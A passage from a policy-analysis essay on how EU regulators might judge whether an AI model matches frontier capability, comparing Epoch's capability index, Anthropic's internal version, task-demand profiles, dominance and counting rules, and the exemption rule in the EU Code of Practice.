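where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. This is the IRT formula with the score on a whole benchmark in place of the answer to one question.

Actual scores scatter around the expected one, and Epoch describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a family of curves that live between 0 and 1:

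$$\text{score} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\kappa,\ (1-\mu)\kappa\big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1 - 4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}.$$

The benchmark's noise, $\sigma_b$, is the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is one half. At an expected score of $\mu$, the standard deviation is $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which shrinks as $\mu$ approaches 0 or 1. With $\sigma_b = 0.10$, scores scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50% and by 6 around an expected 90%. Each benchmark has its own $\sigma_b$, so an unexpected score moves a model's estimate less on a noisy benchmark than on a reliable one. A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch first changes such scores to 0.001 and 0.999.

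Epoch then uses Bayesian statistics to estimate all capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels together. This produces a large collection of plausible sets of values instead of one best set. A model's ECI is the mean of its capability over the collection, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The estimate doesn't use training compute, release date or developer. The ECI therefore offers a different kind of evidence under the AI Act from the presumption at 10^25 operations, which is based on compute.

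The two fixed points are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In every plausible set of values, Epoch computes

$$\mathrm{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}.$$

The two anchor models therefore have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a single value means nothing on its own. When the index started, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

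An authority could count the share of sets of plausible values in which the candidate's capability is at or above the reference model's, instead of comparing two averages, and publish in advance the share it requires. But the interval covers only the uncertainty given the benchmarks in the basket, not the chance that another basket would have been better.

### Models too new or too strong to score

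Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling, but it keeps all the scores of a model that qualifies. Epoch's list of included benchmarks still has a looser rule, under which any four scores are enough.

The stricter rule follows from the shape of the curve. Epoch AI illustrates slopes with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

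| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

On ARC-AGI, an increase from 48% to 52% corresponds to about 0.8 ECI points, while an increase from 95% to 99% corresponds to nearly 8. A few faulty questions could account for the entire increase from 95% to 99%, so scores near the top are weak evidence of how good a model is.

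For a regulator, this creates problems with the models that matter most, which are new models and very strong ones. A new model may have no usable scores from outside its developer, and it may not exist yet at notification. Someone would have to run at least four benchmarks of the right difficulty before its ECI could be compared. A very strong model may score too high on a benchmark for the result to count. ARC-AGI scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 for models with an ECI of roughly 135 to 156. A model at 160 should score about 96%, which would not count towards the four. WeirdML scores stay in range up to an ECI of about 173, but they distinguish poorly between models of similar ability.

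The strongest model on the market could therefore have no ability score until someone builds harder benchmarks. If that model would otherwise be the reference model, an older and weaker one would have to replace it. A regulator would need a separate rule for a candidate that scores above 90% on nearly every benchmark, since that pattern is about the strongest evidence of frontier parity there can be.

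### Two models with the same average

The published slopes also allow a worked example with two invented models, P and Q, which both average 42% on the two benchmarks. P scores 59% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while Q scores 45.5% and 38.5%.

Suppose both benchmarks have the same number of questions and each question is an independent trial, which gives a binomial likelihood. The most likely ability $C$ is then the one at which the actual scores $x$ and the expected scores $\mu(C)$ satisfy

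$$0.08\,x_{\text{WeirdML}} + 0.21\,x_{\text{ARC}} = 0.08\,\mu_{\text{WeirdML}}(C) + 0.21\,\mu_{\text{ARC}}(C).$$

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 59% | 45.5% |
| ARC-AGI | 25% | 38.5% |
| Plain average | 42% | 42% |
| Left side of the equation | 0.0997 | 0.1173 |
| Estimated ability | 141.6 | 143.2 |

Q's estimated ability is about 1.5 points higher than P's. Each of Q's two scores alone implies an ability of about 143, whereas P's WeirdML score alone implies about 150 and its ARC-AGI score about 140. P's estimate is near 140 because ARC-AGI scores rise steeply with ability, so a model at 150 would almost never do so badly on it.

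The left side of the equation is a weighted sum of scores, with 28% of the weight on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Under this simple likelihood, when every model has taken the same benchmarks and the slopes are fixed, ranking models by estimated ability is the same as ranking them by a weighted average whose weights are the slopes. The difficulties affect the ranking only when models have taken different benchmarks. So when there are no missing scores, the earlier objections to averages also apply to IRT, and its weights reflect how sharply each benchmark separates models, regardless of the benchmark's relevance to risk.

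The ECI's own likelihood would give different numbers because it also accounts for each benchmark's noise. The difference would be small if the two benchmarks were equally noisy. But if scores scattered by 5 percentage points on WeirdML and by 10 on ARC-AGI, with the same slopes and difficulties, the most likely ability for P would rise to about 143.9 while Q's stayed at 143.2, reversing their order. These noise levels are made up but not unusual, and they change the order even though they appear in neither model's results.

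### How well one number fits

The current ECI grew out of work by Ho and colleagues, who used the same S-shaped curve with simpler statistics. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. They fixed the scale with a benchmark instead of two models, setting the difficulty to 0 and the slope to 1 for WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

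One check was whether a model's single ability estimate predicts its score on each benchmark. On average, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse.

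In a more demanding check, Ho and colleagues compared their ability estimates with data from outside the basket, METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, each model can complete. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models. This is the best evidence that the estimated ability reflects more than the scores that went into it. However, it comes from software tasks and from models released over several years. When everything improves with time, a high correlation is fairly easy to get, and it is weaker evidence that the estimate can separate two models released in the same month, which is the comparison required to establish frontier parity.

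Refitting the model 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks hardly changed the estimated pace of progress, with a median of 0.54 units a year against 0.55 on the full set. This stability is reassuring for forecasters, but it doesn't show how often two particular models changed places.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers tune models to well-known benchmarks. They estimated abilities separately from recent benchmarks on which some leading developer had published a score and from recent benchmarks on which none had. The estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the ten best models in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other, so an effect of that size could reorder them if it affected only some developers' models.

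They are open about the method's weaknesses:

- They write that capability "of course" cannot be cleanly captured by a single number, and adopted one for simplicity.
- The basket leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and some benchmarks contain many errors.
- The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because hardly any model does well on them yet.
- The method uses each benchmark's average instead of results on single questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight.

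The last point would matter most in a dispute, because whether a set of questions counts as one benchmark or two often depends only on how they were published. Results on single questions would solve this problem, but nobody has released them for many benchmarks. The current index still uses whole-benchmark scores.

Google DeepMind, which provides leading models, funded the paper, and some of its researchers worked on it. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent Epoch product.

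### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It introduced the measure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the company's tests of that model. The AECI uses Epoch's formula but differs from the ECI in many other ways.

| | Epoch's ECI | Anthropic's AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 59 | Hundreds, mostly internal |
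| Models | 264 | About 300, mostly from Epoch's data |
| Several settings of one model | Highest score on each benchmark | A separate entry for each setting |
| Uncertainty | 90% interval from the Bayesian fit | 95% interval from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks |

Anthropic cautions that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, and an AECI of 155 need not mean the same ability as an ECI of 155. Few models have been tested on both Anthropic's internal benchmarks and the public ones, so the link between the two sets of results is weak, as it was when it depended entirely on Model Z.

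Anthropic reports two problems that matter to any regulator who adopts the method. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain. Anthropic also considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make the model's strengths count for more or less. Anthropic's published interval includes some of that uncertainty because it repeated the fit on random subsets of the benchmarks, whereas Epoch's interval does not include it.

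Anthropic uses the AECI to look for a sudden speed-up in its own progress, which could be a sign that AI is accelerating AI research. It divides the trend's recent slope by its earlier slope, and for Claude Mythos Preview the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the data. When Ho and colleagues tried a similar test on simulated data with no speed-up, they got a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Anthropic has kept the measure, and in July 2026 it cited the AECI's trajectory as one of its reasons for finding that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

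Outsiders cannot check the scores. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, takes its values from a plot because Anthropic shared them in no other form. A provider who contested the presumption with a private index of this kind would be asking the Commission to take the benchmarks, the links and the arithmetic on trust.

### A score that depends on everyone else's

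A provider cannot calculate its model's ECI from Epoch's published code and its own results alone. The model's estimated capability depends on the difficulty of the benchmarks, which depends on how every other model did. Adding a model or a benchmark can therefore change all the values, and Epoch AI acknowledges that scores may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed. The set of benchmarks is also growing. The current list has 59, while Epoch's overview page still counts 41. Epoch may also revisit the two anchor points.

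A slight shift in the estimate is harmless on a leaderboard, but near a legal cut-off it could change a provider's duties, as it could under a rule based on ranks. After a successful contest, a provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and it is unclear whether such a shift would count.

Freezing the benchmarks would solve most of these problems. The regulator would run the full estimation once and publish each benchmark's slope, difficulty and noise. A provider could then find its own score by solving one equation with one unknown, as in the example of P and Q, and other companies' releases would no longer affect that score. Hobbhahn and colleagues freeze their table in the same way. But frozen benchmarks become outdated, and quickly at the frontier, so the regulator would have to recalibrate occasionally and could announce each change in advance. The provider would also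 still need someone else to run the benchmarks whose questions are private.

Missing scores are harder to notice with IRT than in a weighted average, because IRT estimates ability from whatever scores are available. A provider who wants to stay out of the class could therefore submit only the benchmarks on which its model does badly. Model P's two scores, taken separately, imply abilities almost ten points apart, which is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to guard against the reverse, developers who publish only their best results. Requiring every provider to report the same benchmarks would prevent selective reporting, but it would also give up much of the method's tolerance for incomplete tables.

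Epoch also concedes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. This method would therefore miss the same hacking specialist that a weighted average misses. Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index uses many benchmarks that the general index leaves out. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) is one sign that the separate indexes contain information the general one loses.

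### Difficulty read from the tasks

The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it. Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a method that Burden and colleagues recommend, instead derives difficulty from the content of each question. They propose it for an earlier legal question, whether a model is general-purpose at all under Article 3(63). They make no claim about which models match the frontier, but the method would also apply to that question.

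It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each question and, following a written rubric, rates how much of each capability the question demands. The scale starts at zero, for no demand. The existing collection has more than 16,000 questions from established benchmarks, and human reviewers have checked the ratings.
2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For one capability and one level of demand, the analyst takes the questions at that level, discards any that demand more of some other capability, and computes the share that the model got right.
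4. The model's ability in that capability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

The result is a profile with one level per capability. Burden and colleagues choose four capabilities from a list of 14 as the core of generality: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They acknowledge that a different selection could be defensible.

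A profile of this kind avoids the objection about shifting scores, because a model's levels depend on its own answers and on existing ratings, so another company's release doesn't change them. New questions can replace exhausted ones without changing the scale. The levels also help predict success on new tasks. Burden and colleagues report that these predictions routinely reach an AUROC of 0.85 or better, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of successes from failures.

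The weak point is what the levels mean. Burden and colleagues would like to define them by the share of people who could solve a question, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3. Confirming this directly at level 5 would take something like 100,000 participants per question, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions and recruiting experts for the hardest. The upper levels, where frontier models are, would then rest on the least human data. The four chosen capabilities also omit planning and social interaction, which are on the longer list and probably matter more to risks such as manipulation or loss of control.

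Burden and colleagues consider turning a profile into a single finding of generality by averaging the domain levels and applying a threshold, or by counting the domains in which the model passes. They compare the arithmetic and geometric means with the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A low score reduces the harmonic mean the most of the three.

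| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |

The choice of mean hardly matters for these models because their abilities are fairly even across the domains, and Burden and colleagues suggest the arithmetic mean as the simplest. The threshold matters far more. They find that a threshold of 3.0 to 3.5 admits many weak models, one of 4.5 or above admits only the very best, and 4.0 fits expert intuition. GPT-4o is their example of a model that a threshold of 4.0 should include, but by their own averages it falls just short, while a much smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 passes. The smaller model's result may reflect reasoning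 training, which raises scores on this sort of question, more than generality. When averages are this close, the exact threshold can decide which models qualify.

Counting passes is just as sensitive. If a model must reach the threshold in every domain, one weak domain excludes it, and the set of qualifying models shrinks fast as the threshold rises. Burden and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring three domains out of four, but note that changing the required number by one would change whether several current models qualify.

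To judge frontier parity, an authority could replace the fixed threshold with the reference model's level in each domain. It would then have four comparisons instead of one score, and would still need a rule for a candidate that is ahead in three domains and behind in the fourth.

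## Comparing benchmark by benchmark

A regulator can compare a candidate with the reference model on each benchmark separately, list which model is ahead on each, and apply a rule to the list, without ever adding a mathematics score to a programming score. A candidate that is ahead in three domains and behind in the fourth is a hard case only if the regulator insists on a single total.

The main advantage is that the Commission would have no weights to defend. A weighted sum treats points on one benchmark as equivalent to points on another, such as 12.6 points on MMLU-Pro to ten on GPQA-diamond, and a provider near the threshold could reasonably ask in court why the first figure was not 10 or 15. Separate comparisons need no such equivalences and no common scale, because each involves two results on the same benchmark. Rescaling a benchmark cannot change which model is ahead on it, and neither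 can the release of a third model, as long as the reference model stays the same.

Comparing benchmarks separately also keeps one result from hiding another, so an evaluator could spot a model that specializes in hacking even if an average or an ability estimate would miss it. The plural "capabilities" in Article 3(64) fits this approach at least as well as it fits a single scale. If the Commission rejected a provider's arguments, it could give its reasons as a list of benchmarks and results that the provider could check one at a time.

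### Dominance

Sometimes the list is so one-sided that the regulator needs no further rule. Model A *Pareto-dominates* model B (the term comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if A is at least as good on every benchmark and better on at least one. With scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ on benchmark $i$,

$$a_i \ge b_i \ \text{for every } i, \qquad a_j > b_j \ \text{for at least one } j.$$

If A dominates B, every weighted average with positive weights puts A ahead. The invented models R (90, 80, 70 and 50) and C (92, 60, 74 and 46) are *incomparable*, since each beats the other on two benchmarks, so their ranking depends on the weights. If the other three benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, C matches or beats R only when mathematics counts for about 3% of the total or less. That may be a good reason to call R the stronger model, but it relies on a judgment about weights, because dominance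 alone doesn't rank the two models.

The models that no other model dominates form the *non-dominated set*. The Act mentions "the most advanced" models without identifying them, and this set is a natural reading of the phrase because, for every model outside the set, some model inside it is at least as good on every benchmark. Of R, C and Model D, only R and C are in the set, because D loses to R on all four benchmarks.

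The set tends to grow with the basket. If no model dominates A, then A beats each rival on at least one benchmark, and it keeps that win whatever the regulator adds. The only exception is a pair of models with identical scores throughout, which a new benchmark can separate. A new benchmark can also bring models into the set, by giving a dominated model its one win. How fast this happens depends on how much the benchmarks resemble each other. If they all put the models in the same order, the set stays at one model. If their orders were unrelated, as though somebody had drawn lots for each benchmark, the expected size of the set among ten models would be:

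| Benchmarks in the basket | Non-dominated models out of ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 9.7 |

Real benchmarks lie between these extremes, because a model that does well on one usually does fairly well on the others. But a regulator who uses many varied benchmarks should expect the set to include many models.

### From any benchmark to every benchmark

A *counting rule* gives an answer even when two models are incomparable. The regulator counts the benchmarks on which the candidate reaches the reference model's score, and requires at least $k$ of the $n$ in the basket. With candidate scores $s_i$ and reference scores $r_i$, the model has frontier parity if

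$$\#\{\, i : s_i \ge r_i \,\} \ \ge\ k.$$

If $k = n$, the candidate must match the frontier on every benchmark, so it has to either equal the reference model on all of them or dominate it. If $k = 1$, matching it on one benchmark is enough, so only a model that trails the reference on every benchmark is excluded. Raising $k$ can remove models from the class but never add them. C reaches R's score on two of the four benchmarks, so it is in the class if $k$ is 1 or 2 and out if $k$ is 3 or 4.

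Because of chance, a rule that requires a candidate to match R on every benchmark is too strict, and a rule that requires a match on at least one is too lenient. Suppose a candidate is exactly as able as R in every area, so that each comparison is a coin toss. It has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching R's score on all four benchmarks and a 15 in 16 chance of reaching it on at least one. With ten benchmarks, its chance of matching R on all of them falls to about 1 in 1,000, so the "every benchmark" rule would exclude almost every model that equals the frontier. The "any benchmark" rule can admit weaker models. A model with a one-in-five chance of reaching the reference score on each of ten benchmarks would reach it at least once 89% of the time.

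A margin of error helps with the first problem. If each benchmark has 200 independent questions and both models get about half of them right, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 5 points from chance alone. If the regulator overlooks deficits of up to 5 points, an equally able candidate has an 84% chance of passing each comparison and a 50% chance of passing all four. A 10-point margin raises the chance of passing all four to 91%. But with that margin, a model that is truly 5 points behind on every benchmark also has a 50% chance of passing all four.

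### The rule in the EU's Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already includes a benchmark-by-benchmark rule. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

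The rule decides exemptions and plays no part in classification. The chapter concerns only models with systemic risk, so a model must already be in the class before its provider has any use for the rule. Under it, a model may count as "similarly safe or safer" than another with regard to a particular systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The provider may then skip some of its commitments:

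- It need not have independent external evaluators test the model for that risk.
- It need not give such evaluators free access to the model after release to monitor that risk.
- It need not publish a summary of its safety report on the model.
- If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, it need not update that report every six months.

Appendix 2.2 of the Code of Practice sets three conditions for the exemption. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The model's scores on "relevant at least state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks" must be "all lower than or equal to" those of a safe reference model. The provider must also know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could reasonably lead to a material increase in risk. A model therefore cannot qualify on benchmark scores alone, and one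 clearly higher score can rule it out.

A safe reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out, or have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models, but for other models only if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. So in most cases, a provider will compare a new model with one of its own. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the provider has six months to find another or take on the duties it had skipped.

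Copies of the appendix differ on which benchmarks are relevant. In an unofficial online edition, Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), the benchmarks must measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to systemic risks, while another copy has only the word "relevant". Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting, refers readers to the AI Office's PDF as the authoritative text. The difference matters because a model could score below its reference on general tests but above it on a hacking test.

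The requirement covering "all" benchmarks has two exceptions. A score counts as equal if it is within "a negligible margin of error" of the reference, so a difference of a few questions between runs need not disqualify a provider. Providers may also disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in the systemic risk. If the reference model scores 70% on a programming test and the new model scores 72%, the provider can still claim the exemption, but it has to explain why the two extra points don't materially increase the risk.

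A third adjustment has the opposite effect. When providers are uncertain about the reference model or the measurements, they must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin", so a provider that knows less should require its model to score further below the reference. The Code doesn't quantify any of the three adjustments, so two careful providers could reach different conclusions from the same scores.

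The rule relaxes a provider's duties, so requiring *all* scores to be no higher than the reference model's protects the public, since even one higher score may be a sign that the model is more dangerous. If the scores were averaged, a provider could offset a higher virology score with a lower mathematics score. Adding a relevant benchmark can only make the exemption harder to get when each benchmark is compared separately. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, counts the notion of safer models among the clauses that keep the Code focused on the frontier.

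Allowances aside, a model loses the exemption as soon as any score is higher than the reference. A classification rule equally strict about missing a dangerous model would put a model in the class as soon as any score reached the frontier ($k = 1$). Copying the word "all" from the exemption into the classification rule would instead require every score to reach the frontier ($k = n$), which is the most lenient rule for providers.

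The Code's caution need not apply to classification, and there are reasons not to apply it there. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warn that hundreds of models may exceed the compute threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to explore thresholds that account for capability. An "any benchmark" rule over a long basket would be hard to reconcile with so few providers.

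The chapter gives much less guidance on a second comparison. A model is exempt from the security commitment, which covers protection against theft, if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The Code leaves open whether "inferior" means inferior on every benchmark or inferior overall. The likely purpose favours requiring inferiority on every benchmark, since a thief gains nothing from a model that is worse than a free one at everything, but may gain a lot from one that is worse on average and better at cyberattacks. The glossary in Zacherl's edition adds that "model" in such comparisons means a single version of a model, so a provider cannot combine the best scores of several open models and compare its own model with the result.

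### Screening steps that can only rule a model out

Hobbhahn and colleagues put separate thresholds in front of their weighted score, mainly to save money. Testing every model on the whole basket would be wasteful when some models are clearly nowhere near the frontier, so the proposal has three steps:

1. Run the model on MMLU-Pro. If it scores below 65%, the regulator does not assume that it has high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
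2. Run it on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the lines are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks, including the expensive tests of longer software and machine-learning jobs, and compute the weighted score.

The percentages are illustrative. GPT-4o scores 8.5, 3.9 and 2.6 points above the three thresholds, so a model can score slightly below GPT-4o on each test and still go on to step 3.

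A model can pass the thresholds and still fall outside the class. One that scores exactly 65%, 40% and 45%, with a perfect score on HumanEval, gets about 0.76 from the study's four-benchmark formula, below the cut-off of 0.99. The thresholds can only rule a model out, and even then the regulator does not assume that it has high-impact capabilities, which is weaker than finding that it lacks them.

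The screening tests can also rule out a model that the weighted score would have admitted. A model with 85% on MMLU-Pro, 65% on GPQA-diamond, 44% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval would get 1.98, twice the cut-off, but it falls one point short of the 45% threshold on MATH-level-5. Whether it is ruled out depends on how step 2 is read. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that a model drops out if it scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively", which could mean that it must fail both tests or that failing either is enough. If either is enough, the screen works like an "every benchmark" rule with low thresholds. That would substantially change a method designed to let strong results make up for weak ones, and it would let a provider avoid the finding by deliberately failing one test.

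### Two cut-offs from poverty measurement

Economists face a similar problem when they decide who is poor. A person may have enough income but no schooling, or good health but no clean water, and adding these together requires deciding how much of one makes up for a lack of another. In *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement*, Alkire and Foster (2011) count deprivations instead, using two kinds of cut-off. The first determines whether a person is deprived in each dimension, such as health. The second sets how many deprivations make that person poor.

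The method carries over to frontier parity almost unchanged, with reaching the frontier in place of being deprived:

| Poverty | Frontier parity |
|---|---|
| Is this person deprived in health? | Does this model reach the frontier in mathematics? |
| In how many dimensions must a person be deprived to count as poor? | On how many benchmarks must a model reach the frontier to be in the class? |
| Union approach: one deprivation is enough | $k = 1$ |
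| Intersection approach: a person must be deprived in everything | $k = n$ |

Economists had traditionally relied on the union approach, which counts people as poor if they are deprived in any dimension, and the intersection approach, which requires deprivation in every dimension. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* treats these as the two extremes of a cut-off for the number of dimensions, while intermediate cut-offs identify people who are "sufficiently multiply deprived". With many dimensions, the union approach counts nearly everyone as poor and the intersection approach almost nobody. Similarly, with a long list of benchmarks, nearly every model would qualify if it had to match the frontier on any benchmark, and almost none would if it had to match on every benchmark.

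The two cut-offs also separate a technical decision from a policy one. How close a score must be to count as matching the reference depends largely on how noisy the benchmark is, which testers can measure. The number of matches required for frontier parity, $k$, depends on the purpose of the Act and can't be settled by measurement. A weighted average combines both decisions in one number. With separate cut-offs, the regulator could replace a benchmark that is no longer useful, along with its margin, without reopening the argument about $k$.

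The analogy is limited because the frontier moves, so a model can drop below the line without any change in its own abilities. A poverty line for schooling might instead be a fixed number of years, and a person who crosses it has escaped that deprivation whatever other people do.

### Testing for dominance

Scores vary from run to run, so a model may appear to dominate another by luck. Statisticians have studied the same difficulty with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as spam and not spam. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, Jansen and colleagues (2022) compare classifiers over many data sets at once. They relate choosing between classifiers under several quality criteria to finding Pareto-optimal options, which are those that no other option dominates.

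Their tool is a generalised version of *stochastic dominance*. In its basic form, A stochastically dominates B if, for every score level, A reaches that level on at least as many data sets as B does, and on more data sets for at least one level. This is easier to satisfy than Pareto dominance, because it ignores which data set each score came from. If A scores 90 and 60 on two data sets and B scores 60 and 89, neither Pareto-dominates the other, but A stochastically dominates B.

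Benchmarks could replace data sets, but the basic form would then treat 60% on a science test as equal to 60% on a programming test. Comparing benchmark by benchmark was largely meant to avoid that assumption. The statistics also work best when the data sets are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, and a regulator's set of benchmarks is usually a short, hand-picked list.

The idea of a statistical test is still useful for the legal finding. Such a test needs a starting assumption that stands until the evidence overturns it, and the burden of proof supplies one. The burden falls on the provider above 10^25 operations and on the Commission below it. The test would show exactly how much evidence each side needed.

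The amount also depends on $k$. Suppose the class includes any model that matches the frontier on at least one of ten benchmarks. To keep its model out of the class, a provider must show that the model trails on all ten. It can test each benchmark at the usual 5% level, because all ten tests have to succeed. To show that a model below the compute threshold matches the frontier on at least one benchmark, the Commission should use a stricter level, about 0.5% per benchmark, because any of the ten tests could succeed by chance.

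### Near misses and incomparable models

The most common complaint about counting matches is that each comparison is all or nothing. Suppose Model S scores 89, 79, 69 and 49, one point below R on each benchmark. S matches R on none of them, so even an "any benchmark" rule excludes it, though its average is only one point lower. If the regulator allows a one-point deficit, S matches R on all four, and even an "every benchmark" rule includes it.

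Margins based on measured noise make such jumps easier to defend but don't remove them. A rule based on an average has only one jump, at its cut-off, while a counting rule has one at the margin on each benchmark and another at the required count.

Like ranks, counts ignore the size of the gaps, so C's 20-point deficit in mathematics would have the same effect if it were 60 points. A regulator could add a veto, so that a model needs two matches out of four and no deficit greater than, say, 15 points. C would then fail because of mathematics. But a veto makes the rule easier on providers and adds another number that somebody has to justify.

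Incomparability is harder to fix, because the non-dominated set can include models that few people would call advanced. For example, one specialist might score 100 and 0 on two benchmarks, another 0 and 100, and a generalist 45 on both. Neither specialist dominates the generalist, yet no weighted average would rank it first, because under any weights at least one specialist averages 50 or more.

Counting against a single reference model restores an answer, but the choice of that model then carries a great deal of weight. Take three models with these scores:

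| Benchmark | Model U | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Programming | 70 | 90 | 80 |

U, V and W have the same average score, but U beats V on two of the three benchmarks, V beats W on two, and W beats U on two. If the rule requires a model to match or beat the reference on two benchmarks, U qualifies and W does not when V is the reference. When W is the reference, V qualifies and U does not.

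### How weights come back

A fair criticism of a counting rule is that it still weights skills implicitly, through the choice of benchmarks in the basket. With three programming benchmarks, one science benchmark and $k = 3$, a model that matches the frontier only in programming is in the class, but a model that matches it only in science cannot be. Equally weighted averages have the same double-counting problem.

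The "any" and "every" rules are much less vulnerable to overlap between benchmarks. Adding an exact copy of a benchmark to the basket changes neither rule's result, and it leaves the non-dominated set unchanged. Overlap distorts the count only under the rules in between, and a regulator who wants a moderate rule would probably choose one of those. One remedy is to group the benchmarks by subject, decide within each group whether the model reaches the frontier, and count subjects, though someone then has to decide where to draw the boundaries between subjects.

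Alkire and Foster's method also allows explicit weights, so that a deprivation in health can count for more than one in housing. *Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification* finds that such weights do not reliably reflect how important each dimension is. For example, if three benchmarks have weights of 49, 49 and 2, and a model needs a total of at least 50, it passes exactly when it matches at least two of them. The benchmark with a weight of 2 therefore has as much influence as each of the others.

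The study characterises each rule by its minimum bundles, the smallest combinations of deprivations that make a person poor. A regulator could likewise publish bundles of benchmarks instead of weights, so that a provider could immediately see whether its model was in the class.

Bundles can also express rules that weights cannot. Suppose the Commission wanted to include any model that reached the frontier in both chemistry and long unaided tasks, or in both hacking and persuasion. With weights, each pair would have to add up to at least the cut-off, so all four weights would total at least twice the cut-off. At least one of two other pairs, chemistry with hacking or long tasks with persuasion, would then also reach the cut-off, and the rule would include unintended models. A list of only the two intended pairs avoids this.

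Comparing benchmark by benchmark still requires someone to choose which benchmarks to include. *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* acknowledges that designing a particular measure involves value judgements. For frontier parity, these would include deciding whether to include persuasion at all.

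## An overall judgment without a formula

Averages, ability estimates and counting rules all require the regulator to settle value judgments in advance, such as how much mathematics matters, and apply them to every model. A regulator could instead make those judgments one model at a time. Officials would gather the evidence about a model, decide whether it matches the frontier and give their reasons in writing. Benchmark scores would be part of the evidence, but no rule would fix how many points make up for a gap or how many wins are enough.

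### Why a regulator might refuse a formula

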